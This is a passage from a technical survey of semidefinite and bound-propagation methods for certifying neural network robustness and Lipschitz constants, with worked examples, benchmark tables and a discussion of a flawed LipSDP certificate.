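On the adversarially trained network at radius 1.0, only 12 images remained undecided. With neuron bounds, the method took 38 to 218 seconds per image on a laptop, about 4 to 16 times as long as the linear relaxation. In 2018, Mosek had taken about 25 minutes per image on networks of similar size. The experiment therefore shows a large gain in speed, but its networks are a tenth the size of the convolutional ones that Dathathri and colleagues had verified.

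### Factorising the doubly nonnegative relaxation

In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues applied the same factorisation to the doubly nonnegative relaxation, using two columns. They tested it on 100 random networks per configuration. On the smallest networks, with two inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output, the local solver found the exact optimum in 95% of the queries. For wider and deeper networks, the share that reached the relaxation's optimum ranged from 84% to 100% across configurations.

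The certificates are harder to obtain because the multipliers are no longer unique. Suppose a neuron is off, so its row of $U$ is zero. Its products with the constant 1 and with another neuron of value 2 are then zero, so the nonnegativity constraints on both products are tight. Their multipliers $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ enter the first-order conditions only through $\mu_1 + 2\mu_2$, so the pairs $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ work equally well. But each pair changes different entries of $Z$, and $Z$ may be positive semidefinite for one and not for the other. A zero row makes the constraints on all its products tight, so there are many such choices, and the local solver returns only one.

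Zhang and colleagues therefore search all valid multipliers for the one that maximises the smallest eigenvalue of $Z$. This search is itself a semidefinite program, with a matrix as large as the one the factorisation was meant to avoid. They solved it with an interior-point method and left a faster search to future work. The search never certified a wrong solution, but in 0.075% of the queries it ran out of time before certifying a solution that matched the exact answer.

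A failed search is harder to interpret. It would prove that the solution is not optimal if the relaxation were strictly feasible, but the formulation of Brown and colleagues rules this out. Because it imposes both $a^\top \lambda = b$ and the squared equation, where $\lambda$ now stands for the program's variables, every feasible $P$ gives, for $w = (-b, a)$ with the constant first,

$$w^\top P w = b^2 - 2b \cdot b + b^2 = 0,$$

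so $P$ always has a zero eigenvalue. A proof of non-optimality would need some other condition, or a reduced version of the program without these directions.

The running-time comparison used a toy network with $k$ inputs and $k$ layers of $k$ neurons, with every weight set to 1 and the input fixed. The factorised method was slower on the smallest cases but scaled much better, and Mosek ran out of memory at $k = 11$. At that size the matrix has only about 300 rows, but there are nearly 50,000 nonnegativity constraints, and a dense system with one row per constraint would take about 18 gigabytes. The reported times include finding the solution but not the certificate.

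### Depth and strict feasibility

The basic relaxation can also have problems with strict feasibility. To measure how this depends on depth, Ueda and colleagues computed the maximum of the smallest eigenvalue over all feasible matrices. The relaxation is strictly feasible exactly when this maximum is positive. They tested 50 instances at each depth, using networks with 20 neurons per layer and MNIST images reduced to 5 by 5 pixels. The solver used 512-bit arithmetic, about 150 decimal digits.

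The number averaged $2 \times 10^{-5}$ at two layers and $4 \times 10^{-9}$ at eight. The solver finished 98% of the instances at eight layers, 18% at ten and none at sixteen. The averages were slightly negative from ten layers on. This must be numerical error, because any run of the network gives a feasible matrix whose smallest eigenvalue is 0.

A solver has trouble whether strict feasibility disappears completely or the eigenvalue just becomes tiny, but it is less clear which happens. Ueda and colleagues prove that strict feasibility disappears if a neuron has an upper bound of 0, but they delete all such neurons before solving. They argue that some neurons that are always off go undetected. The program gives those neurons a positive upper bound, so the proof does not cover them. In exact arithmetic, averaging $vv^\top$ over all the allowed inputs gives a matrix with only positive eigenvalues,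 unless some fixed combination of the activations is constant across the box.

They then tried five remedies on the verification problem itself, using full-size MNIST images and ordinary double precision. The table gives the share of programs solved to a gap below $10^{-6}$.

| Method | 8 layers | 10 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 relaxation | 98% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Layer-wise relaxation of Batten and colleagues | 82% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
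| Tolerance of 0.01 in the ReLU equation | 100% | 100% | 78% | 24% |
| No bounds on hidden neurons | 100% | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| ReLU relaxed to allow small negative outputs | 82% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Rescaled matrix | 88% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Rescaled weights | 88% | 8% | 0% | 0% |

Rescaling helped so little that the choice of units cannot be the main cause. The tolerance helped, but it loosened the bound considerably. Ueda and colleagues did not try facial reduction, because it requires solving further semidefinite programs that may be just as unstable.

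They expect first-order methods to be affected even more, but did not test any. Those methods would still produce valid bounds, but might be slow to find good multipliers. Low-rank methods may work better on shallow networks. Ueda and colleagues also checked one instance for each of Chiu and Zhang's two-layer networks and found values within about $10^{-4}$ of zero. Yet at the smallest radii, the low-rank solver had certified most of the images that survived attack on those networks.

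### Do bounds on hidden neurons help or harm?

Removing the bounds on hidden neurons was the most successful remedy, but in 2018 the same change had left more than 90% of test images without a certificate.

The disagreement is partly about what "harm" means. Ueda and colleagues call the bounds harmful because they threaten strict feasibility, not because they loosen the relaxation. If an activation lies between 0 and $u$, its bound limits the matching diagonal entry of $P$ to $u^2$, and the smallest eigenvalue of $P$ cannot exceed any diagonal entry. A neuron whose output is bounded by 0.001 therefore limits the smallest eigenvalue to at most $10^{-6}$.

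The 2018 figure is also based on a different measurement, the number of certified images. Ueda and colleagues average the change in the optimal value over only the instances that every method solved. Almost all of these had eight layers or fewer, because the layer-wise method solved 2% of instances at ten layers and none with more. The average therefore provides very little evidence about the deep networks for which they recommend removing the bounds, and it doesn't measure how many images would lose their certificates.

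Their networks were also narrower, with 20 neurons per layer compared with 200, 100 and 50 in 2018, and were trained normally rather than adversarially. They also still used the bounds to find and delete neurons that are always off. The quality of the bounds can't explain the disagreement. Their bounds came from bound propagation, which is usually tighter than the interval arithmetic used in 2018, and tighter bounds should help the relaxation more.

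In Chiu and Zhang's results, the effect of neuron bounds varies widely between networks. Adding them raised the number of certified images from 757 to 762 on the adversarially trained network at radius 1.0, but from 187 to 381 on the ordinary one at radius 0.7. These networks have only two hidden layers, so the bounds can help a great deal even in shallow networks. Ueda and colleagues' finding is therefore better evidence about interior-point solvers on deep, narrow networks than about the value of the bounds in general.

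A verifier can solve the program both with and without the bounds on the hidden units and keep the lower of the two results, or drop those bounds only when the solver fails with them. Multipliers found without the bounds remain valid when the bounds are added, with zeros for the extra constraints.

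## How does the method compare with linear bound propagation?

The semidefinite solvers described so far take minutes or hours per image. Bound propagation often takes seconds because it replaces the optimisation program with a calculation that runs through the network layer by layer.

Linear bound propagation puts each ReLU between two straight lines. For a neuron $z = \max(x, 0)$ whose weighted sum $x$ ranges from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$, the upper line joins the ends of the graph. The lower line can be $z \ge \alpha x$ for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Starting from the output, the calculation replaces each activation that has a positive coefficient with its upper line and each one that has a negative coefficient with its lower line. The result is linear in the previous layer's activations, so the same step is repeated until only the inputs remain.

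For the earlier network $z = \max(x, 0)$, $w = \max(\tfrac12 - z, 0)$ with $-1 \le x \le 1$, the true maximum of $w + \tfrac14 x$ is $\tfrac12$, at $x = 0$.

1. Since $z$ lies between 0 and 1, the sum $\tfrac12 - z$ lies between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$. The upper line gives $w \le \tfrac12 - \tfrac12 z$.
2. Now $z$ has a negative coefficient, so we use $z \ge \alpha x$. The objective is at most $\tfrac12 + (\tfrac14 - \tfrac12\alpha)x$.
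3. Over the interval, this is at most $\tfrac12 + |\tfrac14 - \tfrac12\alpha|$.

Both $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$ give a bound of 0.75, while $\alpha = \tfrac12$ gives exactly $\tfrac12$. The verifier α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient steps. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time, as with dual multipliers. The method finds the ranges of the hidden neurons by treating each weighted sum in turn as the objective.

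Linear bound propagation multiplies by the same weight matrices as an ordinary run of the network, and a graphics processor can do this for many neurons and images at once. It doesn't need eigenvalues or a matrix of products.

### Branching with linear bounds

When the bound is too loose, β-CROWN splits undecided neurons into an "on" case and an "off" case. It imposes each case with a multiplier $\beta \ge 0$, because a hidden neuron's weighted sum is not an input and usually can't be restricted by shrinking the input box. Suppose the objective is $x - 2\max(x, 0)$ on the interval from $-1$ to 1. In the "on" case it equals $-x$, which reaches 1 at $x = -1$, outside this case. Since $x \ge 0$ throughout the case, adding $\beta x$ keeps the upper bound valid, and $\beta = 1$ lowers it to 0, the true maximum for this case.

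Linear bounds take little computation per case but may need more cases. In the two-neuron example with a true maximum of 2, splitting one neuron leaves the linear bound at 3, while the semidefinite bound falls from 2.414 to 2.309.

### The single-neuron barrier

Better slopes can tighten the bound only to a limit. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues study every method that replaces each activation function separately with a convex region. For ReLU networks, the best such method is the linear program that uses the triangle for every neuron. Its dual gives the same bound, as does a Lagrangian dual of the original nonconvex problem with multipliers on the equations that link the layers. So for given ranges, no bound-propagation method of this kind can give a tighter bound than the linear program.

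Shor's relaxation also comes from a Lagrangian dual, but its multipliers act on products such as $z(z - x)$. This gives one quadratic function of all the activations, which a single matrix condition bounds jointly. The dual that Salman and colleagues consider treats each neuron separately, with its own range, so it loses the link between neurons that share inputs. This is why the barrier in the two-neuron example is 3 and why the semidefinite bound can go below it.

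Salman and colleagues measured the barrier by solving a linear program for each end of each hidden neuron's range, which took more than 22 CPU-years in total. The table gives results for three MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The first column of results gives the error that an exact solver with a one-hour time limit demonstrated with adversarial examples, and the others give certified errors.

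| Training and change per pixel | Error found | Exact solver | Best linear program | Bound propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 16.3% | 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| Ordinary, 0.03 | 20.4% | 48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| For the linear relaxation, 0.1 | 14.5% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

On the adversarially trained network, the exact solver certified 27 percentage points more of the images than the best linear program. These additional images are robust, but no method within the framework can prove it. The barrier hardly matters on the network trained for the linear relaxation. Salman and colleagues also point out that loose bounds can still be useful in training, since networks trained with interval arithmetic had reached some of the lowest certified errors of the time.

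Branching overcomes the barrier by changing the ranges, and other methods overcome it by relaxing several neurons together. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* relaxes one neuron at a time but treats each neuron as a function of all its inputs rather than of their weighted sum. A fast propagation algorithm based on this idea outperformed the strongest method within the original framework.

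### Boxing a ball

Bound propagation works best when each input has its own range. It does much worse when the adversary can add any vector of Euclidean length at most $\rho$ to the input, because the lines for each ReLU still have to hold over a box that contains the ball of allowed inputs. The smallest such box has corners at distance $\sqrt n\,\rho$ from the centre, where $n$ is the number of dimensions. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, that is 28 times the radius of the ball.

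SDP-CROWN, which Chiu and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the slopes from bound propagation but recomputes the constant term so that it only has to hold over the ball. Their theorem bounds a minimum from below. With the signs reversed to match the convention here, it states that for every $x$ within distance $\rho$ of $\hat x$, every slope vector $g$ and every $\lambda > 0$,

$$\sum_i c_i \max(x_i, 0) \;\le\; g^\top x + \frac12\Big(\lambda\big(\rho^2 - \|\hat x\|^2\big) + \frac1\lambda \sum_i \psi_i^2\Big),$$

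$$\psi_i = \max\{\,c_i - g_i + \lambda \hat x_i,\;\; g_i - \lambda \hat x_i,\;\; 0\,\}.$$

The only new parameter is $\lambda$, one number per layer, whereas a full semidefinite relaxation has on the order of $n^2$ matrix entries for a layer of $n$ neurons.

Chiu and colleagues derive the bound from a semidefinite relaxation. They split each $x_i$ into a positive and a negative part and give each neuron a $3\times3$ matrix for the constant and the two parts. The product of the parts is zero, so they can replace the $3\times3$ matrix with two $2\times2$ ones. Every multiplier in the dual except $\lambda$ then has a closed form.

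We can also check the result directly:

1. Inside the ball, $\rho^2 - \|x - \hat x\|^2$ is nonnegative. Adding $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}$ times this quantity to $\sum_i c_i\max(x_i, 0) - g^\top x$ therefore cannot lower it.
2. The new expression is a sum of separate terms for each coordinate. If $x_i = u \ge 0$, the part that depends on $u$ is $(c_i - g_i + \lambda\hat x_i)u - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}u^2$. If $x_i = -v \le 0$, it is $(g_i - \lambda\hat x_i)v - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}v^2$.
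3. The maximum of $au - \tfrac\lambda2 u^2$ over $u \ge 0$ is $a^2/(2\lambda)$ if $a$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Each coordinate thus contributes at most $\psi_i^2/(2\lambda)$, and adding the constants gives the theorem.

If the ball is centred at zero, the best $\lambda$ gives a constant term of $\rho\sqrt{\sum_i\psi_i^2}$, the smallest valid constant for those slopes. With the slopes from α-CROWN, the constant for the box must be $\rho\sum_i\psi_i$, which can be up to $\sqrt n$ times as large.

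### Two neurons on a disc

Chiu and colleagues illustrate the difference with $\max(x_1, 0) + \max(x_2, 0)$ on the unit disc. The true maximum is $\sqrt2 \approx 1.414$, at $x_1 = x_2 = 1/\sqrt2$.

Each input ranges from $-1$ to 1, so the upper lines give

$$\max(x_1, 0) + \max(x_2, 0) \le \tfrac12(x_1 + x_2) + 1.$$

The sum $x_1 + x_2$ is at most $\sqrt2$ on the disc, so the bound is $1 + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2} \approx 1.707$. SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes of $\tfrac12$ but reduces the constant from 1 to $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}$, since both $\psi_i$ are $\tfrac12$. Its bound is $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2} + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2} = \sqrt2$, which is exact.

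The constant shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt2$, but the bound shrinks by a factor of only 1.21, because bound propagation already uses the disc in its last step. With $n$ neurons of this kind, the bounds differ by a factor of $(1 + \sqrt n)/2$.

In another example, the network computes $|x_1 - x_2|$ on the unit disc around $(1, 1)$, and the slopes cancel, leaving only the constant. Bound propagation gives a bound of 2, and SDP-CROWN gives $\sqrt2$. The box-based method gives a looser bound here because its ranges come from interval arithmetic. The first-layer neurons are always on, so computing the range of $x_1 - x_2$ over the disc would have given $\sqrt2$ without the new theorem.

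Deeper layers also need a ball around their weighted sums. One can centre it on the network's values at $\hat x$. A ReLU never increases the distance between two points, so each layer multiplies the radius by at most the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector. If these factors are large, the ball soon becomes too big to help. Chiu and colleagues therefore retrained all their test networks to keep the product of the factors small.

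### Results for Euclidean perturbations

The largest network had four convolutional layers, three fully connected layers, 2.47 million parameters and about 65,000 neurons, counting the 3,072 input values. It classified 74% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The table gives the share of 200 images that each method proved to be correctly classified and robust. The Lipschitz bound multiplies the layers' stretching factors to bound how far the scores can move. BICCOS adds linear cuts to β-CROWN.

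| Network and radius | Survived attack | SDP-CROWN | Lipschitz bound | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | BICCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 65,000 neurons, 8/255 | 72.5% | 63.5% | 47.5% | 2.5% | 5% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10, 5,650 neurons, 24/255 | 47% | 42.5% | 36.5% | 24.5% | 35.5% | 36% |
| MNIST, 5,598 neurons, 0.3 | 84.5% | 81.5% | 77.5% | 0% | 16% | 17% |
| MNIST, 994 neurons, 1.0 | 54% | 32.5% | 29% | 1.5% | 36% | 38% |

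On the largest network, SDP-CROWN took 73 seconds per image, while β-CROWN and BICCOS used nearly all of their 300 seconds. The Lipschitz bound took about one second for the whole network and still certified far more images than any of the bound-propagation verifiers, partly because the training kept the stretching factors small.

All these results concern Euclidean perturbations, where a radius of 8/255 restricts the adversary much more than it would in the pixel-wise setting. The adversary can change one colour value by 8 of its 255 levels, or all 3,072 values by only about 0.14 of a level each. The 63.5% is therefore not comparable with the earlier CIFAR-10 results, where the adversary could change all the values by 2 levels each.

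Chiu and colleagues could run a full semidefinite relaxation, the low-rank method of Chiu and Zhang, only on the smallest network. It certified 53% of the images, compared with 32.5% for SDP-CROWN, but took about 18 minutes per image instead of 2.5 seconds. The branching verifiers also beat SDP-CROWN on this network. The experiment therefore offers little support for the claim that SDP-CROWN is nearly as tight as full semidefinite methods. SDP-CROWN's main advantage is on networks where those methods are too slow to run.

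The 53% figure is uncertain. In a 2026 paper, Chiu and colleagues report that only 50.5% of images survived an attack on what appears to be the same network and test set. A sound method can't certify an image on which an attack succeeds, so either the test conditions differed or some of the certificates were wrong.

### Affine-image propagation

The 2026 paper addresses SDP-CROWN's dependence on small stretching factors. Suppose two neurons compute $x_1 + 0.9x_2$ and $0.9x_1 + x_2$ on the unit disc. Their possible values fill a thin ellipse along the diagonal, with half-lengths of 1.9 and 0.1. SDP-CROWN encloses this ellipse in a disc of radius 1.9, which is 19 times as wide as the ellipse in its narrow direction. An ellipse aligned with the axes does no better here, because the two neurons have equal ranges.

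Affine-image propagation keeps the weights in the description of the set, so the bound only has to hold for weighted sums that some point in the previous layer's ellipsoid produces. This set is exact for the first layer. In later layers, its error comes from the approximation of the previous layer. The method also chooses the slopes $g$ freely instead of taking them from α-CROWN.

The drawback of the semidefinite method is that its dual requires a large matrix to be positive semidefinite. Chiu and colleagues replace this requirement with a stronger condition that is easier to check. After rescaling, each diagonal entry must be at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Any symmetric matrix with this property is positive semidefinite, so the bound stays valid, though it may be looser. In convolutional layers most of the entries are zero, which keeps the calculation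 fast on a graphics processor.

On the CIFAR-10 network with 65,000 neurons, the new method certified 66.5% of the images, or 70.5% when combined with branching, with 72.5% surviving attack. The second figure took 14 seconds per image on average. The improvement was larger on five networks trained without control of the stretching factors:

| Network and radius | Survived attack | Affine-image, with branching | Affine-image | SDP-CROWN | BICCOS |
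|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary, 0.15 | 98% | 86.5% | 69% | 42% | 30.5% |
| MNIST, adversarial, 0.25 | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.5% | 33% | 3.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary, 8/255 | 75.5% | 61.5% | 51.5% | 34.5% | 25% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial, 32/255 | 63.5% | 49% | 39.5% | 9% | 13.5% |
| CIFAR-10, second adversarial, 32/255 | 53% | 42% | 37.5% | 14.5% | 13.5% |

The Lipschitz bound certified no images on any of the five. These results are stronger evidence for semidefinite bounds than the 2025 ones, because the training did not favour the method. But the networks are small, with two convolutional layers and a hidden layer of 100 neurons. The theorem also extends to pixel-wise boxes, but the experiments did not test them.

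### The verification competition

Bound propagation with branching remains the leading general-purpose approach. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, rank seven tools on 25 benchmarks, with 10 points for a correct answer and a 150-point penalty for a wrong one. α,β-CROWN came first. It combines the slopes and multipliers described above with linear cuts, and uses an exact solver on smaller networks. NeuralSAT came second. It uses a technique from logic solvers in which each failed case helps rule out others. PyRAT, in third place, propagates sets called zonotopes and also branches.

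None of the seven teams mentions a semidefinite relaxation in its tool description. This does not show that semidefinite bounds would lose on every benchmark, because the competition favours tools that handle many kinds of network within a time limit, and the allowed inputs in its robustness problems are usually boxes, for which SDP-CROWN loses its main advantage.

Attention layers, which transformers use to combine information from different parts of the input, are harder for semidefinite methods. Attention multiplies activations, which suits a quadratic program, but it also uses exponentials, which no finite set of quadratic constraints describes exactly. Affine-image propagation supports only ReLU networks. Linear bound propagation can handle attention by putting lines above and below each nonlinear function. The competition included two vision transformers, with two and three layers and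 at most 76,000 parameters. Their designers made them shallow and narrow because transformers are difficult to verify.

### The size of verified networks

The largest network in the 2025 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its properties ranged from changes to a single pixel value to changes to all 150,528. The first kind is far easier to verify, so the network's inclusion does not mean that a tool can verify it against every kind of change. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty in other cases too. One benchmark had networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so a verifier can divide the input square into small pieces.

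Language models are much larger. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has a version with 405 billion parameters, and some later open models have about a trillion. The 405-billion-parameter version is about 3,000 times as large as VGG-16, 160,000 times as large as the largest network in the SDP-CROWN experiments, and more than five million times as large as the competition's vision transformers.

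## Which other properties of networks can be bounded?

The first semidefinite certificate for neural networks did not relax the ReLU. In January 2018, before their work on the ReLU relaxation, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, bounded how fast the margin can change as the input moves. Their method applies to a network with one hidden layer, whose margin is $f(x) = \sum_i c_i \max(W_i x, 0)$. The bound takes four steps:

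1. Move in a straight line from the image $\bar x$ to another point of the box. No pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$, so the margin grows by at most $\varepsilon$ times the largest value on the way of $\|\nabla f\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.
2. The gradient's entry for pixel $j$ is $\sum_i c_i s_i W_{ij}$, where $s_i$ is 1 if neuron $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. Let each $s_i$ take any value from 0 to 1, whether or not some input produces that combination.
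3. Write the sum of absolute values as a maximum over signs $t_j = \pm 1$, one for each pixel.
4. Substitute $s_i = \tfrac12(1 + r_i)$. The expression is linear in each $r_i$ separately, so its maximum occurs where every $r_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$.

The margin in the box is therefore at most $f(\bar x) + \varepsilon G$, where

$$G = \max_{t_j,\, r_i = \pm 1} \; \tfrac12 \sum_{i,j} c_i W_{ij}\, t_j (1 + r_i).$$

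This is a quadratic program over sign vectors, like maximum cut, and the same relaxation gives an upper bound on $G$. (The matrix printed in the paper attaches the linear term to $r$ instead of $t$. For one neuron with input weights 1 and $-1$ and output weight 1, that version gives 1, although the true value is 2.)

The program contains the weights but not the image, so one solution per pair of classes applies to every image. Ten classes give 45 pairs, and solving all 45 programs took about 8 hours for a network with 500 hidden neurons.

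### Training with the certificate

Solving 45 semidefinite programs at every training step would take far too long, so Raghunathan and colleagues use the dual with the eigenvalue repair described earlier. Let $M$ be the matrix of the quadratic form and $N$ its number of rows. For any vector $y$ of multipliers, the relaxation's optimum is at most

$$N\lambda + \sum_i \max(y_i, 0),$$

where $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of $M - \operatorname{Diag}(y)$, or 0 if that eigenvalue is negative. They add this bound to the training loss as a penalty and adjust $y$ together with the weights. A gradient step then needs only one eigenvector per pair of classes, and they reduce the work further by picking one class at random and updating only its nine pairs. The multipliers at the end of training are already a certificate, almost as good as the one from solving the programs fully.

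On MNIST, the trained network misclassified 4.2% of unchanged test images. With changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, an attack raised the error to about 15%, and the certificate proved that no attack could raise it above 35%. Networks trained with ordinary penalties on the size of the weights had error rates above that bound under an actual attack.

The certificate was of little use on networks trained in other ways. An adversarially trained network of the same size had an error of 11% under attack, but its certified error was far higher. This can happen when the effects of neurons cancel. Suppose two neurons have the same input weight of 1, so that they always switch on together, and have output weights 10 and $-9.9$. The margin's slope never exceeds 0.1, but $G$ is 10, because step 2 allows the first neuron to be on while the second is off. Ordinary training does nothing to discourage such cancellations.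 Adding the penalty moves training towards weights for which the bound is close to the true value.

The later ReLU relaxation gave a better bound on the same network because it keeps the link between the inputs and the neurons that are on.

### Lipschitz constants

$G$ limits the margin's rate of change at every input, so it is a Lipschitz constant for changes measured by the largest change to any pixel. For Euclidean distances, a Lipschitz constant of a network $f$ is a number $L$ with

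$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\| \quad \text{for all inputs } x, x'.$$

If a network has Lipschitz constant $L$ and the right class scores at least $g$ higher than every other class, then no change to the input shorter than $g/(\sqrt2 L)$ can alter the predicted class. The factor $\sqrt2$ is the length of the vector $(1, -1)$, which subtracts one score from another. Finding the smallest $L$ is NP-hard (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022, *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*). The simplest upper bound is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants.

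Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, obtain better bounds with a semidefinite program called LipSDP. It uses only one fact about the activation function, that the line through any two points of its graph has a slope between two fixed numbers. For the ReLU and tanh these numbers are 0 and 1. If a neuron's input changes by $a$ and its output by $b$, then $b$ lies between 0 and $a$, which is the quadratic constraint

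$$b\,(a - b) \ge 0.$$

For slopes between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ the constraint is $(b - \alpha a)(\beta a - b) \ge 0$.

Take a network $f(x) = V\phi(Wx + b_0)$ with one hidden layer and slopes between 0 and 1. LipSDP looks for the smallest $\rho$ for which some diagonal matrix $T$ with nonnegative entries satisfies

$$\begin{pmatrix} -\rho I & W^\top T \\ TW & -2T + V^\top V \end{pmatrix} \preceq 0,$$

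meaning that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. Let $\Delta x$ be a change in the input and $\Delta z$ the resulting change in the hidden layer. Multiplying the matrix by $(\Delta x, \Delta z)$ on both sides gives

$$\|V \Delta z\|^2 - \rho\|\Delta x\|^2 + 2\,\Delta z^\top T (W\Delta x - \Delta z) \le 0.$$

The last term on the left is a nonnegative combination of the neurons' constraints, so it is at least 0. Hence $\|V\Delta z\|^2 \le \rho\|\Delta x\|^2$, and $\sqrt\rho$ is a Lipschitz constant. This is a dual certificate for the QCQP that maximises the squared change in the output over input changes of length at most 1.

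For a single neuron with input weight 2 and output weight 3, $T$ is one number. Setting $T = 9$ and $\rho = 36$ gives the matrix with rows $(-36, 18)$ and $(18, -9)$, whose eigenvalues are 0 and $-45$. The bound is $\sqrt{36} = 6$, which is exact.

In general, $T = \|V\|^2 I$ always gives $\sqrt\rho = \|V\|\,\|W\|$, so LipSDP is never worse than the product of the stretching factors. (*Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) proposes half this $T$ to show that a solution always exists. In the one-neuron example, that choice makes the lower right entry zero and leaves the off-diagonal entries nonzero, so no $\rho$ works.)

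LipSDP can give the exact Lipschitz constant for one two-neuron network and a loose bound for another. The function $\max(x, 0) + \max(-x, 0)$ is $|x|$, which has Lipschitz constant 1. The product bound is 2, and LipSDP gives 1, with $T = I$. Changing the plus sign to a minus turns the function into $x$, whose constant is also 1, but LipSDP now gives 2. The slope constraints do not contain the biases, so the bound has to hold for every choice of them. With a bias of 1 in each neuron, both neurons are on when $x$ is between $-1$ and 1, and the function has slope 2 there.

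Fazlyab and colleagues report that LipSDP's bounds on MNIST networks nearly equal the true constants, because the bounds are close to the stretching factor of the product of all the weight matrices, which they treat as a lower bound on the true constant. But for the network that computes $x$, this factor is 2 and the true constant is 1, so being close to it doesn't show that a bound is accurate. The factor is a lower bound on what LipSDP can prove, because LipSDP's bounds must also hold when the ReLUs are replaced by the identity function, whose slope is also between 0 and 1. It is not a lower bound on the constant of a particular ReLU network.

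### A false certificate

The 2019 paper also proposed a tighter version of LipSDP that couples pairs of neurons. This version allows $T$ to include terms $\lambda_{ij}(e_i - e_j)(e_i - e_j)^\top$ with $\lambda_{ij} \ge 0$, where $e_i$ is the vector with 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The argument was that all neurons use the same activation function, so the slope constraint should also hold for the difference between two neurons.

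Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, showed that it does not. Let one ReLU's input rise from $-1.5$ to 0 and another's from 0 to 1. The first output stays at 0, and the second rises to 1. The difference between the inputs has changed by $+0.5$ and the difference between the outputs by $-1$, so

$$b\,(a - b) = -1 \times 1.5 = -1.5,$$

which is negative. (The expression in the paper is twice this, $-3$, although the paper prints $-2$.) The slope constraint compares two points on one curve. Here there are four points, and the two neurons move along different parts of the curve.

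The error makes the final bound wrong too. Pauli and colleagues give a tanh network with two hidden neurons,

$$f(x) = \tanh(x + 1) - \tanh(x - 1) - \tfrac12,$$

which resembles a cosine between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$. Its steepest slope is about 0.93. With $T = (e_1 - e_2)(e_1 - e_2)^\top$, the off-diagonal blocks of the LipSDP matrix vanish, because both input weights are $-1$, and the lower right block is $-T$. The matrix inequality then holds for every positive $\rho$, however small, so the method would "prove" that the network is almost constant.

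Unlike the rounding errors discussed earlier, this failure comes from an error in the theorem connecting the matrix inequality to the network. The inequality itself holds exactly, so a checker using exact arithmetic would accept it. With a diagonal $T$ the theorem is correct, and the bound for this network is 1, about 7% above the true value. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) restricts $T$ to diagonal matrices for this reason, but the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still cites the original lemma for its set of multipliers.

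### Deeper networks

In 2019, LipSDP took about 12 minutes to bound the Lipschitz constant of a network with one hidden layer of 3,000 neurons. It took about as long for a network with 500 layers of 100 neurons each, but only because Fazlyab and colleagues split the network into pieces of five layers and multiplied the pieces' bounds, which gives a looser bound. When a network has several layers, the blocks of the LipSDP matrix that link non-neighbouring layers are zero. Xue and colleagues used this pattern to replace the large matrix condition with an equivalent set of smaller ones, without loosening the bound.

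*ECLipsE* (2024) eliminates one layer at a time. For weight matrices $W_1, \dots, W_N$, the calculation starts with $X_0 = I$ and continues with

$$X_i = \Lambda_i - \tfrac14 \Lambda_i W_i X_{i-1}^{-1} W_i^\top \Lambda_i, \qquad L^2 = \big\| W_N X_{N-1}^{-1} W_N^\top \big\|.$$

Any diagonal matrices $\Lambda_i$ that keep all eigenvalues of every $X_i$ positive give a valid $L$. The method chooses each $\Lambda_i$ with a small semidefinite program, or with a formula in its fastest version. Its running time therefore grows linearly with depth, but its bound can be looser than LipSDP's because it fixes each $\Lambda_i$ before choosing the later ones.

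A Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs can be far too large near a particular input. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, restrict the inputs to a ball and use the resulting range of each neuron's input to tighten the bounds on its slope. A ReLU that is on throughout the ball has slope exactly 1, and a tanh whose input stays between $-1$ and 1 has a slope between 0.42 and 1. On a random network with 30 layers of 128 neurons, the product bound was about $3 \times 10^{10}$. For small enough balls, the local bound came close to the size of the gradient at the centre, 0.0015, which no valid bound can go below.

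Results on random networks overstate the gain, because the product bounds of these networks grow quickly with depth. On an MNIST network with three hidden layers, trained to have small gradients, the average certified radius over 20 test images was 6.14 times the radius from the product bound. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still describes semidefinite methods as much less scalable than multiplying the layers' factors.

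### Networks with a built-in bound

Training can also keep the Lipschitz constant below a chosen value. Pauli and colleagues do this with two copies of the weights. They update one copy to reduce the training loss and use a semidefinite program to keep the other within the LipSDP condition, while a penalty pulls the two together. The second copy satisfies the bound throughout training, but every round requires solving a semidefinite program. The network also tends to fit the data less well as the chosen value gets smaller.

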